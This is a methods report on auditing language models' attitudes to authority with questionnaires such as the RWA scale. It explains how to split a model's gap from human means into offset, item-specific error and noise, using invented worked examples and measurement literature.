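# Separating systematic offset from noise when auditing a model's stance on authority and order

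## What an audit of a model's stance on authority compares

Since about 1950, psychologists have written questionnaires on how far people favour obedience, tradition, punishment and social order. Researchers now audit large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving them the same questionnaires and comparing their answers with those of a human population.

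On a single question, the gap is the model's score minus the population's mean score, and a positive gap means the model's answer favours authority more than the population's average answer does. A gap of half a point may arise because the model leans the same way on every question, because it leans that way only on this one, or because it gave an answer that it would not give if asked again.

### The attitude and its questionnaires

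The central construct is right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), which the psychologist Bob Altemeyer developed in the 1970s and set out in *Right-Wing Authoritarianism* (1981). It combines three attitudes. Submission is a general acceptance of what people in authority say and do, with a readiness to comply. Aggression is deliberate harm to a person or group in the belief that the proper authorities approve of it. Conventionalism is a strong attachment to the traditional norms of one's society. Despite its name, RWA does not measure party politics, as Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) stress in *AuAu*, their audit of 17 language models. Altemeyer defines the relevant authorities as those people perceive as established and legitimate where they live, so a citizen of a communist state who reveres the ruling party could score high.

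RWA replaced an older measure, the F-scale (F for fascism), which Theodor Adorno and three colleagues published in 1950. They wanted to use personality to explain why some people are open to fascism and antisemitism, and they looked for nine traits, including superstition, cynicism and a preoccupation with other people's sex lives. In the original version, agreeing with an item always counted as authoritarian, so people who tend to agree with any statement got high scores. Bizumic and Duckitt (2018), in *Investigating Right Wing Authoritarianism With a Very Short Authoritarianism Scale*, call the F-scale psychometrically flawed and credit Altemeyer with fixing its problems. The F-scale is still used, and Einwiller's team included a German version among the 15 questionnaires in their audit.

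Some of the F-scale's content also survived. The F-scale statement "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn" appears word for word in a three-part authoritarianism scale from 2010.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from moral psychology, includes a similar statement: "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." The theory behind it divides moral concern into five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity), and respondents get a separate score for each. They also rate how much it matters, when they judge right and wrong, whether an action caused chaos or disorder. The authority foundation is narrower than RWA, since it has little to do with harshness towards outsiders. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a related set of short scenes.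 In one, models rated from 0 to 4 how wrong it is for a girl to ignore her father's orders and take the car after her curfew.

The World Values Survey is a large international poll with a few questions about authority and order. Interviewers ask whether greater respect for authority in the future would be a good thing, and which of several national aims matters most, with keeping order in the nation as one of the choices. The survey is useful to an auditor because it covers national samples from dozens of countries, which provide human answers to compare with the model's. But a few poll questions do not necessarily form a coherent scale. Researchers have tried to build an authoritarianism measure from four of the survey's items on child-rearing, and Bizumic and Duckitt cite an internal consistency of 0.26 for it. The customary minimum is 0.70, and 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers.

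### From an answer to a score

Each question or statement in a questionnaire is an item. Most of the items here have an agreement scale, a row of options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. For example, *A Shorter Version of the RWA Scale*, an article on Altemeyer's website The Authoritarians, describes a scale with nine options, from −4 ("very strongly disagree") through 0 (neutral) to +4 ("very strongly agree"). The researcher converts the responses to scores from 1 to 9, with neutral at 5.

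Half of the ten items in that version are reverse-keyed, meaning a person who favours authority would disagree with them. An example from Bizumic and Duckitt's six-item scale is "It's great that many young people today are prepared to defy authority." Before averaging, the researcher flips the score on such items by subtracting it from 10. Suppose someone strongly agrees with the statement about obedient children (+3, which becomes 8) and moderately disagrees with the one about defiant youth (−2, which becomes 3, and 7 after flipping). Both answers now count as favouring authority and average 7.5. Altemeyer adds up the ten scores, for a total between 10 and 90. Dividing that total by ten gives an average on the 1 to 9 range, which is easier to read.

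Questionnaires include reverse-keyed items because some people agree with almost anything. When a questionnaire has equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items, that habit raises half of the scores and lowers the other half. Not every questionnaire is balanced this way, and Einwiller and colleagues suggest that even in those that are, rejecting a reversed statement may not express quite the same attitude as endorsing the original.

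### How a model fills in a questionnaire

The simplest method is to test a model the way people are tested. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the original instructions and answer options, one item at a time so that earlier items could not influence later ones. They firmly told the models to stay within the options, which reduces refusals, and used a short script to extract the chosen option's number from each reply. Because a model's choice of words is partly random, the same prompt can produce "agree" on one run and "neutral" on the next, so Jung's team ran everything five times. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten separate queries per question. For the others, the developer discloses the probabilities behind the model's top answers, so he computed a weighted average from those instead of repeating the query.

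People rarely use chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions, so some auditors let the model write freely. In one part of *AuAu*, the model reasons through a statement in its own words, and three other language models judge where the reply falls on the agreement scale. When the researchers rated replies by hand, they often found the exact position ambiguous, so they kept only the direction of each rating. They counted a reply as authoritarian only if all three judges put it on that side. The headline figure in *AuAu* is therefore the share of answers that favour authority, and slight agreement counts as much as strong agreement.

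### Low, neutral or high

Auditors still need a reference point to interpret a score, and they use at least three. For example, an invented model answers ten balanced items. After flipping, four of its scores are 7, two are 5 and four are 3, for an average of 5.0. The average on the same items in an invented country is 6.0.

A model that gives a rating of 5 is exactly neutral compared with the middle of the scale, but a full point low compared with a country whose average rating is 6. Kirgis makes the second kind of comparison, subtracting the average rating of a nationally representative American sample from each model's rating.

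The third reference point is zero agreement. For Einwiller and colleagues, a non-authoritarian respondent disagrees with every authoritarian statement and agrees with every reversed one. The invented model sided with authority on four items out of ten, so its rate of 40 percent counts as high. Einwiller and colleagues calculate that choosing at random among the closed options would give an authoritarian answer 44.7 percent of the time, and they hold that even rates below that show substantial endorsement. This standard makes sense if the concern is what users will read. But it is an odd way to measure the model's own lean, because a program that answered at random would have no lean and still fail badly.

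The middle of the scale has problems too. Some questionnaires do not offer it. The agreement items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, have six options and no neutral one. The middle is also not where people score on average. *The April 2021 Morning Consult Eight Nation Survey* (Altemeyer, 2023) reports mean totals on a 20-item RWA scale from 83.0 in Germany to 94.3 in the United States. If the 1 to 9 scoring applies there as well, answering "neutral" throughout would give a total of 100, which is above all eight national means. The American mean would then be about 4.7 per item, and the invented model, though mild compared with its invented country, would lean slightly further towards authority than the American public.

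### Offset, item-specific error and noise

A family weighs five pieces of luggage on the bathroom scale before a flight and again at the airport. Each of the four suitcases comes out 1.5 kg heavier at home than at the airport, while the ski bag comes out 1 kg lighter because its end rests on the edge of the bath. On average, the bathroom scale reads 1 kg too heavy, and this average is the offset. The ski bag's difference is 2 kg below the offset and will stay there as long as the bag rests on the bath. This is item-specific error, and each suitcase also has half a kilogram of it in the other direction. Noise is the few hundred grams by which the reading for any one piece varies each time somebody lifts it off and puts it back. Weighing everything ten times and averaging would shrink the noise but leave the offset and the item-specific error unchanged.

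In an audit, the offset is the average gap across all items on a scale, a consistent lean towards or away from authority. Item-specific error is the part of an item's deviation from that average that persists when the auditor repeats the item. Einwiller and colleagues mention a case that would produce such error, in which a developer trains a model always to oppose the death penalty. The model would then score low on the few items about capital punishment, but its answers on obedience or tradition might not change. Noise is the variation between repeated runs and between wordings that the auditor meant to be equivalent.

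The luggage example is partly misleading because the airport's scale is correct, or nearly so, whereas a population's mean is only the average answer of a certain group of people. "Error" here means a departure from that mean, and it doesn't show who is right about authority.

### One respondent, asked many times

The audit also compares something like a single respondent with a population. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, includes human answers to a 22-question RWA scale, with an average of 6,918 responses per question. Those responses vary because people disagree with one another. Ten runs of a model are more like asking one person the same question ten times and wiping their memory in between. The variation between runs is noise, so running the model 6,918 times would give a very precise average for that one respondent but no information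 about a population. Some gap between the model and the human mean is to be expected, because almost any individual out of those thousands would differ from the mean on most questions.

Jung and colleagues explicitly treat a model as an individual, and they leave out some standard checks on a questionnaire's quality because those require a sample of people who differ from one another. They note that other researchers instead create such a sample by telling the model to answer as different invented characters, or personas, though the results may then depend on the characters chosen. In *The Ethics Engine*, a software tool for giving models psychological questionnaires, Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) go further and regard the change in answers between a progressive and a conservative persona as the most informative part of the data. That change is not noise in the sense used here, because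 the two instructions are not meant to be equivalent.

### The claims that rest on audits

Some audit claims compare a model with the public. For example, Kirgis concludes that most models give authority less weight than Americans do. Other claims describe what a model agrees with, regardless of public opinion. Einwiller and colleagues report substantial agreement with authoritarian statements in every model they tested. Their audit also supports comparisons between models, for example by country of origin, and between one model's answers before and after an operator adds a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views. These comparisons don't require a human population as a reference.

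Among people, RWA scores predict prejudice against outsiders and support for harsh sentencing. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos make the more ambitious claim that a high score lets researchers use fifty years of such findings to interpret a model's behaviour. Jung and colleagues dispute this inference because they found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality poorly predicted what models did in practical tasks.

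Authors also use all of these results to argue that a model is or is not aligned, meaning that it behaves in line with some set of human intentions or values, but they often don't specify whose. A reader of Kirgis might assume the values are those of the average American, while a reader of *AuAu* might assume they are those of liberal democracy, so a model could pass one test and fail the other with the same answers.

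## Splitting the gap into offset, item-specific error and noise

An auditor who puts each of six statements to a model ten times has sixty gaps and usually wants to report one figure. Positive and negative gaps cancel in a plain average, so auditors often square each gap before averaging. The average squared gap also splits exactly into one part for the offset, one for item-specific error and one for noise.

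### The equation

Number the items i = 1, …, k and the runs r = 1, …, R. Then

gᵢᵣ = b + dᵢ + eᵢᵣ

The left side, gᵢᵣ, is the gap on item i in run r. The typical gap on item i is the average the auditor would get by repeating the item forever. The offset b is the mean of the typical gaps over all k items. The item-specific error, or item deviation, dᵢ is the typical gap on item i minus b. The noise eᵢᵣ is the gap in run r minus the typical gap on item i. By definition, the item deviations average zero across the items, and the noise on any item averages zero over many runs.

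Squaring the right side gives six terms:

gᵢᵣ² = b² + dᵢ² + eᵢᵣ² + 2bdᵢ + 2beᵢᵣ + 2dᵢeᵢᵣ

Now take the average over all items and endless runs. The term 2bdᵢ vanishes because the item deviations average zero, and the last two vanish because the noise does. Therefore

expected squared gap = b² + V + σ²

where V is the variance of the item deviations (the average of dᵢ² over the k items) and σ² is the noise variance of a single answer. If some items are noisier than others, σ² is their average. Averaging R independent runs before squaring shrinks the last term to σ²/R.

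The derivation requires deciding which items belong to one scale, and that decision matters more than it may seem. It doesn't require a normal distribution or randomly chosen items.

### Two models with the same total

This example uses an invented questionnaire of six items, scored from 1 to 5, with the reverse-keyed items already flipped. Items 1, 3 and 5 concern punishment, and items 2, 4 and 6 concern obedience. The scores below are the models' typical scores, without noise.

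| Item | Human mean | Model A's score | Model A's gap | Model B's score | Model B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 4.4 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | −0.5 | 3.7 | +0.9 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 3.8 | +0.8 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 |

Model A's six gaps add up to −4.8, so its offset is −0.8. Subtracting that from each gap leaves item deviations of −0.2, +0.1, +0.3, −0.4, +0.2 and 0, whose squares average 0.057. Adding the squared offset, 0.640, gives 0.697, which is also the average of the squared original gaps.

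Model B's gaps add up to zero, so its offset is zero and its item deviations equal its gaps. The squares of those gaps also average 0.697. An auditor who published only that number would not distinguish a model that is milder than the public on every question from one that matches the public on average.

Now suppose each answer has a noise variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of half a point. A model that answers an item with 2 half the time and 3 the other half, for a typical score of 2.5, has this much noise. The expected squared gap of one answer rises to 0.947 for both models, and about a quarter of that is noise.

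Model B shows that the offset depends on which items are scored together. It is harsher than the public on punishment, by 0.83 on average, and more permissive about obedience by the same amount. If the auditor scored the two topics separately, the same answers would give a large offset for each, and the variance of the item deviations within each topic would be only 0.002. A total score for authoritarianism can therefore average away two strong leans, and a finding of no offset applies only to the particular set of items scored.

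A small squared gap also doesn't show that a model answers like a human. A program that ignored the questions and answered 3 every time would have an average squared gap of 0.127, far below that of either model.

### What other summaries leave out

Auditors often prefer the average absolute gap, which drops the minus signs without squaring. It is 0.80 for Model A and 0.83 for Model B, so it distinguishes them no better than the squared version does. Noise also affects it unevenly. Suppose Model A answers 2 on item 1 in 40 percent of runs and 3 in the rest. The gaps are −1.6 and −0.6, and their average size is 1.0, the same as it would be without noise. But if the human mean on an item were 2.5 and a model alternated between 2 and 3, the typical gap would be zero while the average absolute gap would be 0.5. An auditor therefore cannot correct for noise by subtracting a fixed amount from the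 average absolute gap.

Correlation doesn't measure offset, because adding the same amount to all of a model's scores leaves it unchanged. Across the six items, Model A's typical scores correlate 0.72 with the human means and Model B's correlate 0.42. Model A ranks the statements in fairly similar order to the public, but its correlation would still be 0.72 if its offset were zero or +0.8, so a high correlation with human means is not evidence against a lean.

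Noise makes the correlation a worse guide. Model A's typical scores vary little from item to item, so half a point of noise can easily change their order. In a single run, Model A's correlation would usually fall to about 0.35 and Model B's only to about 0.38, leaving almost no difference between them.

A significance test measures how surprising data like these would be if the true offset were zero. A standard t-test on the six typical gaps gives a p-value below 0.001 for Model A and exactly 1 for Model B. B's result means only that its gaps cancel out, but a reader could take it to mean that B answers as people do. With many runs, even a small offset can be significant, and a reader could mistake it for a large one. Suppose a third model had an offset of −0.05 on the five-point scale and no item deviations. A hundred runs of the six items would give 600 answers and a standard error of 0.02,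 so the auditor could truthfully report a significant departure from public opinion.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared offset | 0.640 | 0 |
| Variance of item deviations | 0.057 | 0.697 |
| Noise variance of one answer | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Expected squared gap of one answer | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Average absolute gap, without noise | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with human means, without noise | 0.72 | 0.42 |
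| p-value for the offset, without noise | below 0.001 | 1 |

### Why a squared offset from few answers is too large

So far the true offset was known. A real auditor has to estimate it from the average of the observed gaps, and some noise survives in that average. Squaring then turns the surviving noise into a positive number whichever way it went. If the noise in different answers is independent, then

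expected value of the squared estimate = b² + σ²/(kR)

For a single run of six items, the excess is 0.25/6, or 0.042. Model B has no offset, but an auditor who ran it once would typically measure one of about 0.2 in either direction.

To correct for the excess, the auditor estimates it from at least two runs and subtracts it. For each item, the auditor computes the variance between runs (dividing by R − 1), averages it over the items to get s², and subtracts s²/(kR) from the squared estimate. If two runs of Model B gave an average gap of 0.15, with s² equal to 0.25, the squared estimate would be 0.0225 and the correction 0.0208, leaving only 0.0017. The result can be negative, even though it estimates a square. An auditor who averages over many models or scales should keep the negative values, because rounding them up to zero brings the excess back.

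The item deviations need the same correction, and the problem there is bigger. Noise adds (σ²/R)(1 − 1/k) to their observed variance, which for six items is 0.208 with one run and 0.021 with ten. Model A's true variance is 0.057, so a single run would make its item-specific error look nearly five times as large as it is. If the auditor has switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words and repeated answers are identical, s² is zero and the correction changes nothing, even though rewording an item slightly might still change the answers.

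The results so far describe the offset on these six items. Often the claim is about the model's attitude to authority in general, which makes the six items a sample of those the auditor might have asked. More runs do not reduce the uncertainty from having so few items. If we treat the items as a random draw and assume that no noise remains, the 95 percent interval for Model A's offset runs from about −1.07 to −0.53, and the interval for Model B's runs from −0.96 to +0.96. Model B's lack of lean on these items is therefore compatible with a general lean of almost one point in either direction. Questionnaire writers don't pick items at random, so these intervals are rough, but they show that large item-specific error weakens any general conclusion about offset.

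### Disagreement among people is not model error

The gap uses the population's mean. Some evaluations instead compare a model's answer with the answers of individual people, and that brings in another source of squared distance. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, sets out the identity that separates it. Let Y be the answer of a randomly chosen person to an item, μ the mean of such answers, v their variance, and m the model's score. Then

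expected value of (Y − m)² = v + (μ − m)²

The first part, v, is the spread of opinion, and the second is the squared gap. No predictor's error can fall below v, because one answer cannot match everyone when people disagree. Yang calls v the irreducible error.

If the variance of opinion on each of the six items is 1.2, the expected squared distance between a random person's answer and one answer from Model A is 1.2 + 0.697 + 0.25, or 2.147. More than half of that would remain even if the model reproduced the human means perfectly. The comparison can also hide an offset. The expected squared distance between two random people's answers is twice the variance, or 2.4, so Model A is closer on average to a random person than two people are to each other, even though it leans 0.8 points away from authority.

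Yang's second part still combines the offset with the item deviations. A companion result in the same paper separates them. For any set of weighted numbers, the average squared distance from a fixed point equals their variance plus the squared distance of their mean from that point. For the six typical gaps, with equal weights and zero as the fixed point, this gives V + b². An auditor could use unequal weights to count some items more than others.

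Yang uses these identities in an argument that a well-calibrated language model can replace human subjects wherever only averages matter. That argument relies on assumptions about the training data, including that the data represent the population. The identities follow from algebra alone, so they hold for any model.

The human means also have sampling error. With a variance of 1.2 and a hundred respondents, this error adds about 0.012 to the squared gap on each item, roughly a fifth of Model A's item-specific part. With the thousands of responses per question in *SimBench*, it is negligible.

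### Seventy years of the same algebra

Psychologists faced this problem when measuring how similar two people's test results were. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser addressed it in a technical report, *Similarity between persons and related problems of profile analysis* (1952), and in a journal article a year later. Their 1953 terms for describing a set of scores are elevation, scatter and shape, defined here as in the workshop slides *Person-Target Profiling* (2003). Elevation is the mean of the scores. Scatter is the square root of the summed squared deviations from that mean, so it measures how widely the scores vary. Shape is the pattern of highs and lows that remains once two profiles have the same elevation and scatter.

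The offset is the difference in elevation between a model's scores and the human means. Scatter and shape together account for the item deviations. About 0.335 of Model B's 0.697 item-specific error comes from scatter, because the model exaggerates the differences between statements, scoring them from 1.8 to 4.4 while the human means range from 2.6 to 3.6. The other 0.362 comes from shape, because the model puts the statements in the wrong order. For Model A, scatter contributes 0.007 and shape 0.050.

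Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a report that became a well-known article in 1955, extended the split to people who predict how others will fill in a questionnaire. Researchers at the time read the overall accuracy of such predictions as a measure of empathy. Cronbach showed that squared error contains four components:

- *Elevation* compares the judge's average prediction with the average actual answer. It corresponds to the squared offset.
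- *Differential elevation* reflects errors about which people give higher answers overall.
- *Stereotype accuracy* reflects errors about which items get higher answers from the group. It corresponds to the item deviations.
- *Differential accuracy* reflects errors about how a particular person departs from the group on a particular item.

An audit that compares one model with a population's means involves only elevation and stereotype accuracy. The components that describe individuals matter when a model has to imitate particular people.

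Cronbach's objection to mixed scores applies directly here. In one study he discusses, group members estimated what percentage of their group would agree with various attitude statements, and the leaders made smaller errors. The leaders might merely have used the right part of the percentage scale, rather than understood their group's opinions better, because the score combined elevation with stereotype accuracy. Cronbach's one firm recommendation was to measure the components separately.

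Cronbach illustrated the method with eight candidates for a job as interviewer, who interviewed each other and then predicted each other's answers to eight questions. One of them ranked the questions almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.92 between his predicted item means and the actual ones. His stereotype accuracy was still poor because he spread the item means too widely, with a standard deviation of 0.76 against an actual 0.44. Model B's problem is partly the same. Eight people are far too few to generalise from, as Cronbach himself says, but the example shows that a high correlation and a large error can occur together.

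Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein brought the split to a wider audience in their book *Noise*. They define bias as the average error across many judges assessing the same cases, and noise as the variability of those errors. The mean squared error is then bias squared plus noise squared, so noise, which people tend to overlook, counts in the same way as bias. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman described the equation as "completely trivial" but extremely important.

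They divide noise further into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is a constant difference between judges. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies their scheme to cancer treatment, gives the example of an oncologist who consistently outlines larger areas for radiation than a colleague does. Pattern noise is inconsistency in how judges handle specific cases, such as particular types of tumour. Part of it is occasion noise, which comes from passing causes such as fatigue, and the rest is stable pattern noise. A reviewer of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books was convinced by its argument that pattern noise usually exceeds level noise.

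These terms differ from the ones used in audits. Stable pattern noise is close to what this report calls item-specific error, and only occasion noise is noise in the sense of σ². Level noise has no counterpart in an audit of a single model, because it is a difference between judges. If an auditor treated Models A and B as two judges, their average error of −0.4 would be bias, and each model's distance of 0.4 from that average would be level noise. Model A's offset of −0.8 would then be part bias and part noise, and the proportions would change if a different model replaced B. Readers of an audit that reports "noise" may therefore want to check which of these the term refers to.

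The human answers a model is compared with can be noisy in the same ways. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined two tests that rely on people's labels and found enough noise to change estimates of how well systems such as ChatGPT perform, often by statistically significant margins.

### A published split of absolute error

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) studies whether a language model can stand in for a specific person, and decomposes the gap between predicted and actual answers on real data. In the main dataset, GPT-4.1 predicted each participant's answers in new studies using a description drawn from earlier surveys. The analysis covers 1,728 people and 133 items, with all answers converted to a 0–100 scale.

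Items accounted for 9.5 percent of the variation in the absolute error of the model's predictions, participants for 5.2 percent, and the remaining 85.3 percent was specific to one person's answer to one item. These shares do not correspond to item-specific error, offset and noise. The participant share reflects whether the model's errors are consistently larger for some people than for others. The remainder mixes noise with stable personal quirks, because each person answered each item only once. A constant offset that made every error equally large would not appear in any of the shares, since they describe how errors vary around their average size.

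Absolute errors can be badly misleading about item-specific error. Across the six items, the absolute gaps for the two invented models have a variance of 0.057 for Model A and only 0.002 for Model B. Model B's error is entirely item-specific, but splitting its absolute error gives almost no item effect because its gaps are all about the same size and only their signs differ. Cronbach thought absolute and squared error would ordinarily give about the same results, and preferred squares partly because they are easier to handle mathematically. He may have been right about overall accuracy, but the two measures can give very different components.

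The same paper also examines a second dataset, in which other researchers had fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller version of GPT-4.1 on people's survey answers. The correlation between the model's average prediction for each item and the human average fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but the average absolute difference between the two barely changed, from 11.5 to 11.8 points. The absolute difference alone would not have shown that the model had largely lost its ability to predict which items people score high.

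Ahn and colleagues also tested a baseline that, like the program that always answers 3, uses no information about the person. It predicts each answer as the average of other people's answers to that item, and it was more accurate than the language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

Their most useful result for an auditor comes from the second dataset, in which 2,057 participants answered the same items twice, about four weeks apart, so stable differences can be separated from noise. Of the variation around the item means, 38.8 percent was noise, 6.4 percent came from people who consistently answered higher or lower across the items, and 54.8 percent came from stable departures on particular items. Among these participants, item-specific differences from the population therefore accounted for about 8.5 times as much variation as general ones.

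By that standard Model A would be unusual for a person, since its squared offset is eleven times the variance of its item deviations. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 49 items covered many topics and a high answer to one had no particular connection with a high answer to another. On a questionnaire where every item concerns authority, people who score high on one statement tend to score high on the rest, so the general part should be larger. An auditor can work out how much larger from the human data if the same people answered all the items and at least some of them answered twice.

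## Measuring noise across runs, wordings and judges

The worked example assumed that the noise in one answer had a known variance of 0.25. A real auditor has to measure it. Repeating the questionnaire ten times with the same prompt measures how much the answers vary between runs, but not how much they would change with a slightly different instruction or a different judge (the language model that scores free-text answers). The choice of instruction or judge could shift all sixty answers in the same direction, which would look like an offset.

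Generalizability theory, a standard tool of educational measurement, separates sources of noise such as runs, wordings and judges. Cronbach and Gleser published its founding text with two colleagues in 1972. The researcher first estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, then calculates how precise a different design would be.

### From a crossed design to variance components

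The first stage needs a crossed design, in which every item appears under every wording and each combination runs at least twice. Six items, five wordings and two runs make 60 answers, the same number as running all six items ten times under one wording. If each item had its own wording instead, the auditor couldn't tell whether an odd answer came from the item or the wording.

Number the wordings j. The gap on item i, under wording j, in run r is then

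gᵢⱼᵣ = b + dᵢ + wⱼ + xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ

The offset b and the item deviation dᵢ are defined as before, but they now average over wordings as well as runs. The new term wⱼ is how much wording j shifts the answers to all items, and xᵢⱼ is any further shift specific to item i under wording j. For example, an instruction that asks for a "personal view" might soften a model's answers about punishment without changing those about obedience. The term eᵢⱼᵣ is the remaining variation between identical runs.

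This is called a mixed model because it combines fixed quantities, such as b, with quantities that the researcher regards as random draws, such as wⱼ. The variance of each random part is a variance component. Researchers usually use software to estimate all the components at once, but the arithmetic is simple when the set of answers is complete. Suppose the true components are 0.02 for wordings, 0.10 for combinations of item and wording, and 0.25 for runs.

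1. The variance between the two runs of each combination estimates the run component directly, at 0.25.
2. Average the two runs, then subtract the item's average and the wording's average. The remainders have a variance of 0.10 + 0.25/2, or 0.225. Subtracting half the run component leaves 0.10.
3. The averages of the five wordings have a variance of 0.02 + 0.10/6 + 0.25/12, or 0.0575. Subtracting the last two parts leaves 0.02.

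Without the subtraction in the last step, the wordings would look nearly three times as influential as they are. These figures are expected values, and an estimate from a small sample can easily be zero.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the method to language models under the name "total evaluation error". Its simulations suggest that usable estimates need at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs. A pilot of 180 calls (30 items, two wordings, three runs) is enough to show which component is largest. Many authority questionnaires have fewer than 30 items, so an auditor using one can measure the run component well but will get only rough estimates of the others.

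The auditor also cannot safely reuse figures from another study, because the amount of noise can depend on what is scored. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and 100 runs of each combination. They scored the same replies for the originality of the ideas and the number of ideas. Variation between runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 10.6 percent of the variance in originality, but 33.7 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. The prompt accounted for 36.4 percent and 4.2 percent respectively.

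Most of that prompt effect probably isn't noise, because five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona. Only four made small changes, such as reordering the text or adding spelling mistakes.

### Projecting the error of a planned audit

Once the components are known, the auditor can work out the error of an audit that nobody has run yet. For k items, W wordings and R runs of each combination,

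error variance of the offset = V(items)/k + V(wordings)/W + V(items × wordings)/(kW) + V(runs)/(kWR)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. More runs shrink only the last term. More wordings shrink every term except the first, and more items shrink every term except the second, so adding items does not reduce a shift caused by a single wording.

Messing tested such projections on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with an answer key, by comparing two strategies. The first was to ask each question three times in one wording. The second was to follow the projection by adding questions until the pool of 200 ran out, then adding wordings. At large budgets, the second strategy had half the error of the first for the same number of calls.

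### The questions asked, or all the questions like them

The first term belongs in the formula if the claim is about the model's attitude to authority in general, because the six items are then a sample, as before. If the claim is only about these six items, they are fixed and the term drops out.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two targets separately. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential similar questions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

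The six-item example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the gaps given earlier are the true ones and the auditor runs each item ten times in one wording. Assume for now that wording has no effect. With items fixed, the standard error of the offset is the square root of 0.25/60, about 0.06, for both models.

If the six items are treated as a sample from a larger set, the standard error must also include the variance between items. Dividing the sum of the items' squared deviations by five instead of six, because they are a sample, gives a variance of 0.068 for Model A and 0.836 for Model B. Model A's standard error rises to the square root of 0.068/6 + 0.25/60, about 0.12. Model B's rises to about 0.38, and a hundred runs per item would lower it only to 0.37.

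The auditor can get the larger figures more quickly by averaging the runs for each item, taking the standard deviation of the six averages and dividing it by the square root of six. NIST points out that this common calculation gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. For Model B, it would make the fixed-item interval nearly six times too wide.

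Comparing the two models gives a case like NIST's. Model B scores 0.8 higher than Model A on average. If we treat the items as fixed, the standard error of that difference is 0.09, so B is clearly more authoritarian on this questionnaire. If we treat them as a sample, the standard error is 0.35 and, with only six items, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.7, so another six questions of the same sort might not put B ahead.

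The table gives the standard error of the offset under four designs, with the invented wording components, 0.02 and 0.10, included again. The last design assumes that six further items would vary as much as the first six.

| Design | Answers | Items fixed, either model | Model A, items sampled | Model B, items sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 items, 1 wording, 10 runs | 60 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
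| 6 items, 1 wording, 100 runs | 600 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 6 items, 5 wordings, 2 runs | 60 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 12 items, 5 wordings, 1 run | 60 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Ten times as many runs hardly reduce the error. Spreading the original 60 answers over five wordings nearly halves the fixed-item error without requiring more answers, but it barely helps Model B when the items are treated as a sample, because B's uncertainty comes mostly from having so few items. An auditor who ran only the first design and computed a standard error from the repeated runs would report 0.06 instead of the correct 0.20.

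Even the sampled-item figure depends on the questionnaire covering the subject. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test with plenty of slurs but no coded hate speech, which would precisely measure only part of toxicity. Similarly, an RWA questionnaire that covered obedience and punishment but not convention would miss part of RWA, and the omission would not show up in any variance component.

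### When a language model does the scoring

Free-text audits need a judge, and judges differ. If J judges score every answer, the projection gains three terms:

V(judges)/J + V(items × judges)/(kJ) + V(wordings × judges)/(WJ)

The run term is also divided by J. The first new term poses the main risk to an offset, because a judge that scores every reply half a point more authoritarian than other judges do adds half a point to the model's measured offset. With only one judge, an auditor can't distinguish this shift from the model's own lean using the data.

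Messing measured these terms on AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 hazard categories. Four models each answered 36 prompts, giving 141 replies after three refusals were excluded. Three judges marked each reply safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five wordings of the judging instruction and three temperatures (the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words), for 50,760 judgments in all. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the overall safe rate. Differences between replies within a hazard category accounted for 20.8 percent, disagreement between judges about particular replies for 16.7 percent, and differences in how the wording affected each judge for 12.4 percent.

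The 43.8 percent figure describes the error in the average. For a single judgment, the choice of judge explains only 0.8 percent of the variance, while variation between repeats explains 21 percent. The judge matters more than repeats in the average because the design divides the repeat component by 50,760 and the judge component by only three. The judges' safe rates had a standard deviation of only about two percentage points, but averaging had left little other error.

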